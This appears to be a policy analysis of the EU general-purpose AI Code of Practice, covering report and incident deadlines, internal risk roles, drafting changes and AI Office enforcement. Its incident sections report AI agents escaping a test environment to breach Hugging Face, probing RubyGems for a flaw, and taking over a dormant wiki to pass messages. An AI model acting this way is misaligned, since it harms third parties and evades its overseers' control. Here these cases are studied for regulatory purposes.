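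Embedding evaluators in a company would give them much more than three days with a finished model. They could see how the company chose its tests and when it decided to stop testing. But someone who works beside a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them, so the AI Office is considering rotation and cooling-off periods.

The chapter doesn't mention embedded evaluators. But the January workshop is meant to cover the state of the art in embedding evaluators, so the AI Office may come to expect this practice for some risks under Measure 3.2.

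## Reports, incident deadlines and internal responsibilities

Most of what the AI Office knows about a provider's tests, tiers and safeguards comes from documents that the provider writes. The chapter lets providers decide much of what goes into these documents, but it sets exact deadlines for them and for reporting serious incidents. It also requires each signatory to make particular people responsible for systemic risk, and describes one way of doing so in detail.

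### The timetable for a new model

A provider must notify the Commission when its model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. A signatory then has four weeks to confirm its Framework, and must do so at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. Samwald and colleagues define a "confirmed" document as one approved under the company's own procedures. The signatory must give the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework within five business days of confirmation.

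For example, a provider might notify the Commission on Wednesday 1 September 2027 and release its model on Wednesday 6 October.

| Latest date | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2027 | Confirm the Framework |
| 29 September 2027 | Give the AI Office access to it |
| 6 October 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 27 October 2027 | Give it the Model Report, if the provider qualifies for the longest delay |
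| 6 April 2028 | Update the Model Report, if the model is still among the provider's most capable |
| 6 October 2028 | Assess the Framework |

The AI Office would have the Framework for a week before the release and might receive the Model Report on the day itself. The provider doesn't have to wait for a response to either.

A provider may delay the Model Report by up to 15 business days, but only if the AI Office considers that the provider is acting in good faith and the provider sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the provider's reasons for judging the risks acceptable and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape. The provider must still complete the full risk assessment before the release.

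A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model for every systemic risk. Providers must also update a report within a "reasonable amount of time" whenever something, such as a serious incident, materially undermines their justification for proceeding. However, if a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the update and the underlying assessment before releasing the change.

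The yearly Framework assessment covers whether the company's processes still suit its models and whether the company has followed those processes. It must record each departure from the Framework and the reasons for it. The assessment is due sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that something has undermined the Framework or will do so. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but doesn't mention the assessment. The AI Office might therefore have to ask for the assessment to find out that a company had recorded breaking its own rules.

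### What a Model Report must contain

In a Model Report, a signatory must:

- describe the model's architecture, training, capabilities, versions and uses, and how it is meant to behave, including its system prompt (the instructions it receives before a conversation starts)
- justify its decision to proceed
- document the risk assessment, evaluations and mitigations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
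- outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and how future versions may differ
- include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why no outsider evaluated the model
- describe anything about the model that materially changes the risk landscape, such as a training technique that makes powerful models much cheaper to build

Five samples can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model tried to deceive its testers in 2% of runs, five random samples would include no such run about 90% of the time. With 150 samples, the chance of missing it would be about 5%. The AI Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the provider must include any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if the random draw missed it.

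The public may see much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information. SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep more detailed descriptions of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least ten years after release, in case the AI Office asks for them.

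### Deadlines for serious incidents

By July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Measure 9.3 of the Code sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm.

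| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has longer to report a death than a hacked server, probably because an attack can continue or spread to other victims, so an early warning is more useful. The 2-, 10- and 15-day limits resemble those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The drafters added the five-day limit themselves.

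The initial report covers seven subjects:

- when the incident started and ended
- the harm and the victims
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the available material on the model's role
- the company's response
- anything the company recommends that the authorities do

While the incident remains unresolved, the company must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved, adding a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring. The company must keep its incident records for at least five years.

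All four initial deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they allow more time in "exceptional circumstances". A company that monitors its models badly will find out later and can report later. The drafters tried to limit this by requiring signatories to review police reports, news and social media, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. The AI Office could therefore ask both when the company found out and when it would have found out with adequate monitoring. The drafters also pointed out in a recital that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident, so it has to start keeping records beforehand.

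### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

An OpenAI agent that had escaped its testing environment attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't detect the breach for days. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

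If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach fell on Saturday 25 July. The limit in Measure 9.3 is in days, whereas the deadlines for Frameworks and Model Reports are in business days. If the five days had run from the end of the attack, the limit would have been 18 July, two days before OpenAI knew. The date could be earlier if OpenAI suspected its models' involvement before 20 July, because the Measure covers cases where a company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved.

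If OpenAI filed its initial report on 25 July and the incident was still unresolved, the first intermediate report was due by 22 August. The due date of the final report depends on when OpenAI adopted corrective measures to repair the harm where possible and address the related systemic risks. If it had done so by 31 August, for example, the final report would have been due by 30 October.

OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, a September 2026 article about a different incident. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted an official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before the public knew. For OpenAI, that means by 21 July, well within the limit. But an informal warning isn't necessarily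 an initial report on all seven subjects, and neither article dates the formal report, so it is unclear whether OpenAI met the deadline.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report the breach, for two reasons.

The first is the type of harm. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing readings, so the five-day limit may apply only to breaches that also cause one of the listed harms. An intrusion into a company's servers could count as serious harm to property, but this is debatable. Hardwareluxx's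 *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the attack had not affected other customer-facing models and datasets on Hugging Face.

The second concerns the stage of development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the European policy think tank cep, argues that no clear reporting duty applied because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) noted that nobody knows how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reported a Commission official's view that the Act can apply if the escape affects the EU market.

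However, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that the agents ran on two models, and only one of them was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*. Article 2(8) is a poor fit for a model already on the market, so OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting if it had used only the unreleased model. Measure 9.3 also covers indirect involvement, so OpenAI couldn't avoid it by showing that the unreleased model had done most of the hacking. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be.

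The Code is clearer on the second point. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But the AI Office can fine a company only for breaching the Act, so the Code's wider commitment would be hard to enforce on its own.

Two other incidents show how much depends on the definition. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers claimed that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had carried out harmless tasks. Euractiv reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report and suggested that the company might be interpreting the duty to report narrowly.

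In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that a Commission spokesperson confirmed a filing but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote later in September that OpenAI had not reported the case. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI reported an event that seems to fall below the legal threshold. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that one of the chapter's recitals makes such reports easier, because it says that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

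A near miss is an event in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own, but one may require them to reassess the Framework or update a Model Report.

### Who is responsible inside the company

Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must assign four responsibilities:

- oversight of the company's systemic risk management
- ownership, which means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents
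- support and monitoring of the people and processes involved
- assurance, which means advising the board or another independent body on whether the arrangements are adequate

The company must divide these responsibilities among its board, executives, operational teams and any internal or external auditors. It can otherwise assign them in a way that suits its structure.

The Measure also describes an arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A board committee or another suitable independent body is responsible for oversight. Executives who run activities such as research or product development are responsible for the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance. Smaller companies can use a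 simpler version.

Suppose a company's chief scientist leads both model training and risk assessment. The company can't rely on the presumption, because the person checking the risks also runs the work that creates them. It could still argue that it has defined all four responsibilities clearly and that its auditors checked the chief scientist's conclusions. The AI Office might reasonably reply that someone whose main job is to finish the next model will find it hard to recommend a delay.

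This presumption offers much less protection than Ofcom's safe harbour because it covers one Measure of a voluntary code rather than a statutory duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) argues that even the Code as a whole "cannot discharge a duty". The structure must also be "appropriate for the systemic risks", so the AI Office could object to a risk committee that met for only an hour a year.

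DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study the Commission published in October, examines how to interpret this part of the chapter. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification, analysing the Measure's wording, context and purpose and comparing it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends implementation priorities for all three Measures in Commitment 8 and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. The checklist doesn't bind signatories, but a company that ignored it might find it harder to explain an unusual structure.

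The other two Measures are looser. Measure 8.2 requires the management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to those responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture" and gives possible signs of one, such as anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. Not retaliating against whistleblowers is listed only as one of these signs, although the chapter forbids retaliation against outside evaluators who follow its conditions. EU whistleblower law still applies to employees, and Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an AI Office tool that lets them report problems anonymously.

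| Provision | Grade | What the signatory decides |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework and give access on time (Measures 1.1, 1.4) | Fixed requirement | Its own approval procedure |
| Assess the Framework at least every 12 months (Measure 1.3) | Fixed requirement for the interval, required process for the content | How to judge whether the Framework is adequate |
| Supply a Model Report by release (Measure 7.7) | Fixed requirement, with a conditional delay | Whether to seek the delay |
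| Cover the listed subjects in the report (Measures 7.1–7.5) | Fixed requirement for the subjects, required process for the content | What to argue and how much detail to give |
| Update reports on the most capable models every six months (Measure 7.6) | Fixed requirement, with three exceptions | Whether an exception applies |
| Update other reports when circumstances change (Measure 7.6) | Required process | Whether the justification still holds, and often how quickly to finish |
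| Track serious incidents (Measure 9.1) | Required process | How thoroughly to look |
| Meet the initial, intermediate and final deadlines (Measure 9.3) | Fixed requirement | Whether an incident is serious, and when it is resolved |
| Assign the four responsibilities (Measure 8.1) | Fixed requirement for the four, required process for their allocation | Who holds each one |
| Adopt the described structure (Measure 8.1) | Replaceable measure, with a presumption for those who adopt it | Whether to use another structure |
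| Provide resources and promote a healthy risk culture (Measures 8.2, 8.3) | Required process, with examples for culture | How much to provide and what to promote |
| Keep incident records for five years and model documentation for ten (Measures 9.4, 10.1) | Fixed requirement | Where to keep them |
| Publish summaries (Measure 10.2) | Required process | Whether publication is necessary, and what to remove |

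### Whether reporting duties change conduct

A company could meet all of these deadlines and still release a dangerous model. A critic could fairly say that this part of the chapter is vague about safety, though it is precise about paperwork. Incident reports also come too late to help the first victims, and writing them may take engineers away from fixing the problem.

The Model Report has more influence on what a company does, because the company must normally finish it, including its explanation of why the risks are acceptable, before it can sell the model. The company's own procedures may require an executive to approve that explanation, and employees with doubts have an obvious time to raise them. The company can still write a weak justification based on lenient risk tiers.

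Incident deadlines affect conduct less directly, by making companies prepare to meet them. If a company deletes its agents' logs after seven days and discovers an attack on the tenth, it can't reconstruct what happened. To report properly, it has to keep logs for longer and have people who can interpret them. Better logs also help it notice the next attack sooner.

The effect also depends on what the AI Office does with the information. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their models' attacks. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said that in its first requests the Office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. This question is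 about how companies test their models now, so a provider that can't answer it well has a reason to improve its containment before the next test.

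## How the wording was negotiated and how the AI Office interprets it

When the Commission asks whether models run in environments they can't break out of, it is being stricter than the chapter. Samwald and colleagues listed sandboxes as one way to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out, but a provider may use another method. The AI Office has to interpret many provisions like this one. Earlier drafts would have left it less to interpret, because they contained numerical targets, named technical standards and a common approach to risk tiers.

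### Five changes between the drafts

The Code's thirteen authors published the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) in December 2024 and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) the following March, four months before the final text. The number of Commitments on systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and ten in the final text. The authors merged many of them, so the lower number doesn't in itself mean that the chapter requires less.

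| Point | Second draft | Final text | More or less specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | About 50, many with numerical targets | None | Less |
| Compulsory risks | Five, including large-scale illegal discrimination | Four, without discrimination | Shorter list, but a more structured search for other risks |
| Security | RAND's SL3 for every signatory | A Security Goal set by each signatory, with a minimum close to SL3 | Less about the level, more about some measures |
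| External evaluation | Only if the provider can't show that the model adds no risk, or lacks expertise | For every systemic risk, with two exceptions | More |
| Reporting | Incidents "without undue delay", Framework review every six months | Incident deadlines of 2 to 15 days, Framework assessment every 12 months | More for incidents, but less frequent reviews |

The performance indicators were the most prescriptive part of the second draft. For the highest risk tier, 80% of a company's evaluations were meant to be state of the art, and other researchers were meant to have reproduced half of them. Larger companies were meant to spend 10% of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The most demanding indicator concerned elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. For the highest tiers, a company's engineers were meant to spend 75% as many hours on elicitation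 as on the company's largest project unrelated to safety.

The drafters dropped all the indicators from the third draft and told readers not to expect them in the final version. They said they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Many of the indicators measured paperwork, so the loss is smaller than it looks. One was the percentage of identified risks for which the company had defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A company could have met that target by setting the tiers so high that no model would ever reach them. The indicators about resources would have been harder to meet through paperwork alone, although a company might have relabelled some ordinary research as safety research.

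The third draft moved discrimination from the list of compulsory risks to a list of risks that companies could consider. The final text defines the remaining risks somewhat more broadly. Chemical and biological risks now include accidents as well as attacks, and manipulation can involve a few powerful decision-makers as well as a large population. The second draft mostly encouraged companies to look widely for further risks, whereas the final text makes them compile a list, analyse it and decide which risks are systemic.

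On security, the second draft required protection "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" and encouraged companies that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. The third draft kept SL3 as a minimum but allowed an equivalent goal. The final text doesn't mention SL3, though its glossary describes almost the same attackers. The final text is also narrower, because the second draft covered unreleased algorithmic insights as well as model weights, while the measures in Appendix 4 mostly protect weights. The second draft called for frequent reviews by an accredited outsider, but the final text requires outside reviews only where a company's own expertise is inadequate. Some details became more exact, such as how often companies must audit access to the weights, which changed from "on a regular basis" in the second draft to at least every six months in the final text.

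The external evaluation requirement, by contrast, became stricter during drafting. Under the second draft, a company needed outside assessors for a risk only if it couldn't show that its model was no riskier than those already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. The third draft made outside assessment the normal rule before release. The final text keeps that rule but uses the benchmark test in Appendix 2 instead of the loose comparison with other models. It also defines independence more strictly, replacing the second draft's "sufficient levels of independence" with a ban on any financial, operational or management dependence.

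Reporting requirements became stricter in some ways and looser in others between the second draft and the final text. The second draft repeated the Act's phrase "without undue delay" for incidents and gave no number of days. It also required companies to keep incident records for only 12 months, compared with five years in the final text. However, it required companies to review their Framework every six months and send the review to the AI Office within five business days. The final text requires a review only once a year and doesn't require companies to send it.

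### The common scale that disappeared

The final text omits two provisions on risk tiers that were in the second draft, and this probably matters more than most of these changes. Companies were to define their tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" wherever possible, and to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable. Under that wording, two providers with equally capable models would have had trouble defending first cyber tiers of 25% and 50% on the same test.

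In December 2024, the drafters' principles included the possibility of more prescriptive "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a particular dangerous capability would need particular safeguards. The drafters also expected the final Code to be more detailed than the draft. By March 2025, they had removed the if-then idea from their principles and had also dropped the performance indicators that would have tracked the safeguards.

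The final text is firmer about stopping, however. The second draft only required a company to describe in its Framework the conditions under which it would not proceed. Measure 4.2 of the final text forbids a company to proceed unless it has found the risks acceptable. But the final text also drops the provisions that might have given "acceptable" a common meaning.

LexisNexis, the legal publisher, described the third draft as a shift from prescriptive rules to results-focused expectations. This fits the indicators, but the change was less sudden than that description suggests. The second draft already took an "outcome-based approach" to safety mitigations and listed them only for companies to consider.

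### What companies objected to

The second draft included notes explaining many of the changes from the first, which show where companies influenced the text. Providers worried that sending a Model Report to the AI Office would look like asking permission to release a model. The second draft clarified that the report was due on the day of release, and only encouraged companies to send it two weeks earlier. The final text omits that encouragement.

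Providers also said that publishing Model Reports was overly burdensome and went beyond the Act. In response, the second draft let them remove sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would bring little benefit to society. It still required them to publish some form of the report for every model, whereas the final text requires them to publish a summary only if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

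In this round, respondents raised a particularly good objection to the first draft's requirement that the Model Report match the documents a company used for its own decisions. They warned that lawyers might then insist on strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The requirement was meant to reveal a company's reasoning but could have discouraged employees from writing it down, and the drafters removed it.

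The unsigned industry paper that objected to the detailed security rules proposed that the Code rely more on technical standards such as ISO 27001. The second draft already mentioned that standard but also required companies to follow a list of practices. Part of the disagreement was about whether meeting a recognised standard should be enough. Using a standard saves a company from doing similar work twice, but a general information security standard barely addresses the risk of a model trying to copy itself.

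Meta remained dissatisfied with the final text. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it would slow the development of advanced models in Europe and harm European companies that wanted to build on them.

Kaplan's short statement didn't name the measures he had in mind. He may have meant external evaluation, since the Act lets a company test its model internally. He may also have meant the deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, since the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention such breaches. His point about scope therefore has some basis. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because Meta has the same legal duties without signing and a less certain way to meet them. But signing would have given the AI Office many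 more promises to check, and a company that expected to disagree with the regulator might reasonably prefer to avoid that.

### The complaint that the authors weakened the text

Civil society groups and some politicians made the opposite complaint. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen to object that the third draft made it voluntary to assess some risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Gaia Marcus, the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, responded to the same draft by comparing general-purpose models to car engines. She argued that we regulate the safety of the engine and don't leave it to separate checks on each car that contains it.

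Her comparison supports including discrimination as a risk, because the developers of recruitment tools may lack the access or expertise to find a bias their tools inherit from the model. The second draft's definition of the risk mentioned bias spreading in this way. The comparison works less well for harms that depend mainly on how a particular tool uses the model, such as whether an employer lets it reject candidates without human review.

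Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, also objected to the process, complaining that the companies developing the models had privileged access to the drafters. The companies did have dedicated workshops. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced more of them, as well as extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on the models. All participants could comment in writing, and the second draft received 336 submissions. Still, a company that can explain in a meeting why a rule won't work has an advantage over a charity that submits written comments.

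The drafts support the complaint on some subjects but not on others. On the whole, the changes made companies more accountable to the regulator but less so to the public. The public lost most, because companies no longer have to publish something about every model or assess the risk of discrimination, and whistleblower protection, once a separate Commitment, is now only one of several possible signs of a healthy risk culture. The AI Office gained deadlines for reporting incidents, longer records and stricter rules on outside evaluators. Independent researchers also did better, because a company can normally delay publication of their findings for only 30 business days, compared with a 60-day notification period in the second draft.

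### How the authors explained their choices

The drafters gave practical reasons for leaving the choice of safety mitigations open. They wrote in the second draft that the field had few established solutions, and that a fixed set of safeguards might become outdated or even counterproductive. For monitoring after release, they wanted to avoid prescribing a single technique that might not suit a company's business model.

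They also warned against proxies, which are easy to measure but only loosely related to safety. This is a good reason to reject a target for research hours. In the third draft, they still wanted specific Measures, but also a Code that would be easy to update as technology changed. In its announcement, the Commission stressed the same balance.

These reasons explain why the chapter is more detailed about passwords and encryption than about refusal training. They don't explain why the common scale for risk tiers was dropped. Companies could have used the same scale without using the same safeguards, and the second draft required it only "where possible". Rapid technological change also doesn't explain why the public should see fewer Model Reports.

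According to a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the Commission appointed the chapter's authors as independent experts with backgrounds in industry, academia and policymaking. The AI Office gave them legal advice and organisational support, but it must now apply wording it didn't write, unlike Ofcom, which writes the codes it enforces.

### Who gives the open terms their meaning

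The second draft defined state-of-the-art evaluations as those that most AI safety researchers would accept as among the best indicators of what a model can do. An outsider could in principle have checked whether an evaluation qualified by surveying those researchers. The final definition refers to the forefront of the field but doesn't specify who decides where that is.

The final text also omits many of the second draft's references to the AI Office. Under that draft, the Office's guidance could have influenced risk tiers, safety mitigations, Model Reports and incident reports. Companies could have used outside assessors that the Office had recognised, and the Office could have listed evaluation methods that weren't rigorous enough. The final text mostly relies instead on the recital under which signatories interpret the whole chapter in line with the Office's guidance on the Act. The recital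 covers more subjects than the earlier references did, but it is a weaker basis than a Measure and has little effect until the Office issues guidance.

Much of the interpretation since then has taken place in the Signatory Taskforce. The AI Office announced the group on 2 February 2026 to help companies apply the Code coherently, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Establishment of the Signatory Taskforce of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Office also chairs it, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a news briefing on EU digital regulation.

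The Taskforce has discussed some of the provisions that give companies the most trouble. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Taskforce's third meeting covered how to estimate when models will reach higher capability levels and how to identify harmful manipulation scenarios. Measure 1.1 requires the timing estimates but doesn't prescribe a method.

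According to CADE, the fourth meeting, in July 2026, dealt with marginal-risk clauses, and the AI Office also said there that usage analysis "can support" monitoring after release. Digital Magazin makes the stronger claim that a company that tests its model only once no longer meets the Commission's expectations, and that some providers will have to rebuild their processes.

Measure 3.5 has required monitoring after release since the Code was published, although the magazine makes this sound like a new duty. The measure also lists privacy-preserving analysis of a model's inputs and outputs among the methods companies must take into account. The AI Office added an explanation of how the results could be used. Suppose a provider assumed that its model would mostly answer short questions, then found from its logs that a fifth of business customers let it run unsupervised for hours. The provider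 might have to update its Model Report, because the assumption behind its risk assessment was wrong.

A company could still choose another method, but it would now have to explain that choice to a regulator that had publicly recommended usage analysis. The recommendation would matter less for a downloadable model, because its provider may never see the usage logs.

### Formal questions and the powers behind them

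The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, asking about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while other reports give 24 August. The earlier date is somewhat more likely because the 29th was a Saturday.

The AI Office can ask such questions under Article 91 of the AI Act, which lets the Commission demand documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. A formal request must state its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

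Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this if the company's information isn't sufficient to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel. It can ask for access to the model through a software interface or by other technical means, including source code.

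These powers are only useful if the AI Office has people who can interpret the results. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, a reposted Commission announcement, says the Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and had recently met for the first time. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. His work includes model testing and evaluation.

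Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a company reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also request that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding, which could turn a vague duty into a precise one for that company. For example, a company might promise to give outside evaluators at least 15 business days with each new model, and the Commission could then make that minimum binding.

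A company can be fined under Article 101 for failing to answer a formal request, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a measure requested under Article 93. If the AI Office formally asks how long outside evaluators had with a model, the company must therefore answer truthfully, even though the Code doesn't set a minimum time. But it doesn't have to give evaluators more time just because the AI Office asked about it.

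No decision against a provider under these powers appears to have been published by early December 2026. The AI Office therefore hadn't yet tested any of its interpretations in a formal case, and no court had reviewed them.

### Ways to write firmer rules

The chapter's wording also appears not to have changed since July 2025. The AI Act provides several ways to replace or supplement it.

| Route | Who writes the rules | Effect on companies | Main obstacle |
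|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Code | Experts and participants in a process that the AI Office organises | Applies to signatories that accept the new version | Companies can decline to sign |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Gives companies that follow it a presumption of conformity | It can take years |
| Implementing act | The Commission | Sets common rules for all providers | The AI Office must first find the Code inadequate |
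| AI Office guidance | The AI Office or the Commission | Guides how signatories interpret the Code | It can't add duties that the Act doesn't contain |

Revising the chapter would be the most direct way to add, for instance, a common scale for risk tiers. Under the Act, the AI Office is to encourage and facilitate reviews of codes, particularly when new standards emerge. But according to the third draft's preamble, any updates would need companies' signatures. If a revised chapter were much stricter, some signatories might keep to the old version or leave, and the AI Office would have to decide whether following the old text was still adequate. The largest companies therefore have some influence over any revision, especially if several object together.

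The second and third drafts described the Code as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard. Many companies would probably prefer a standard, since it would offer the presumption of conformity that the Code lacks. It wouldn't necessarily be stricter than the Code, because companies send their own experts to standards committees, while small charities often can't afford to take part for several years. A standard would be most useful where engineers already agree on good practice, as they largely do on encryption and access control. It would be less suitable for deciding how much risk of a biological attack society should accept.

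An implementing act would apply even to Meta. But the Commission is unlikely to adopt one soon, because it and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate. The AI Office would have to conclude that something important had changed, for example after a series of serious incidents at companies that had followed the Code. The Office would also lose some goodwill among companies that had signed voluntarily.

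### Whether interpretation makes the chapter stricter

Because these routes are slow or difficult, most new detail will probably keep coming from meetings, questions and guidance. Digital Magazin argues that the Taskforce's detailed work makes individual clauses more binding, and that companies that ignore its signals risk being caught unprepared at the next inspection. This is partly right. A statement at a meeting can change how much a company has to explain if it departs from an example in the Code, but it can't turn that example into a fixed requirement.

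The effect is likely to be strongest where the chapter requires something "adequate" or "appropriate". Suppose the AI Office learns that eight providers gave outside evaluators between 3 and 20 business days, and it tells the three with the shortest periods that it expects at least 10. If they comply, 10 days becomes the shortest period among the eight, and the AI Office will have made the chapter more prescriptive without changing its text. A ninth company that offers 4 days would then have difficulty claiming that it follows best practice, because the glossary defines best practice by what providers accept.

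A company that disagrees with the AI Office's interpretation can point to the text, and it may have a better argument than the regulator. The recital on interpretation refers to "AI Office guidance on the AI Act", and it isn't clear that a remark in a Taskforce meeting qualifies. The AI Office can also change its interpretation more easily than it could amend the Code, so a company that spends millions on new monitoring software after one meeting has no guarantee that the interpretation will be the same a year later.

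The main objection is that this way of making rules is less transparent than amending the text. The Code's drafters published successive versions, invited comments and explained many of their changes. But in the Taskforce, the AI Office meets the companies it supervises, and researchers and campaigners can only read a short report afterwards. They can't see the evidence the companies presented or respond to it during the discussion. They know even less about the AI Office's private dialogues with individual companies. If the AI Office told one provider that three days of outside testing was enough and another that it wasn't, the difference might never become public.

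Ofcom's procedure is much more open, because it consults the public on each measure before Parliament sees the result. A small forum and a large platform can read the same text, and a children's charity can object before it takes effect. But consultation takes time, and even a measure that Ofcom accelerated took more than a year. The AI Office published its report on the July meeting 17 days after the meeting. New models appear so often that waiting a year to clarify how companies should monitor them would be a serious drawback.

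Some secrecy is also justified. Companies are more likely to describe a weakness in their safeguards if their competitors and potential attackers won't read about it. That justifies keeping the evidence confidential, but not the AI Office's interpretation of the Code. The AI Office already publishes some of its thinking, including the October study on internal responsibilities and the results of its workshop on evaluators. It could also publish the questions that come up in its dialogues with companies, along with its answers, without naming the companies. Ten days of outside testing could then become a public expectation that other companies could plan for and critics could challenge.
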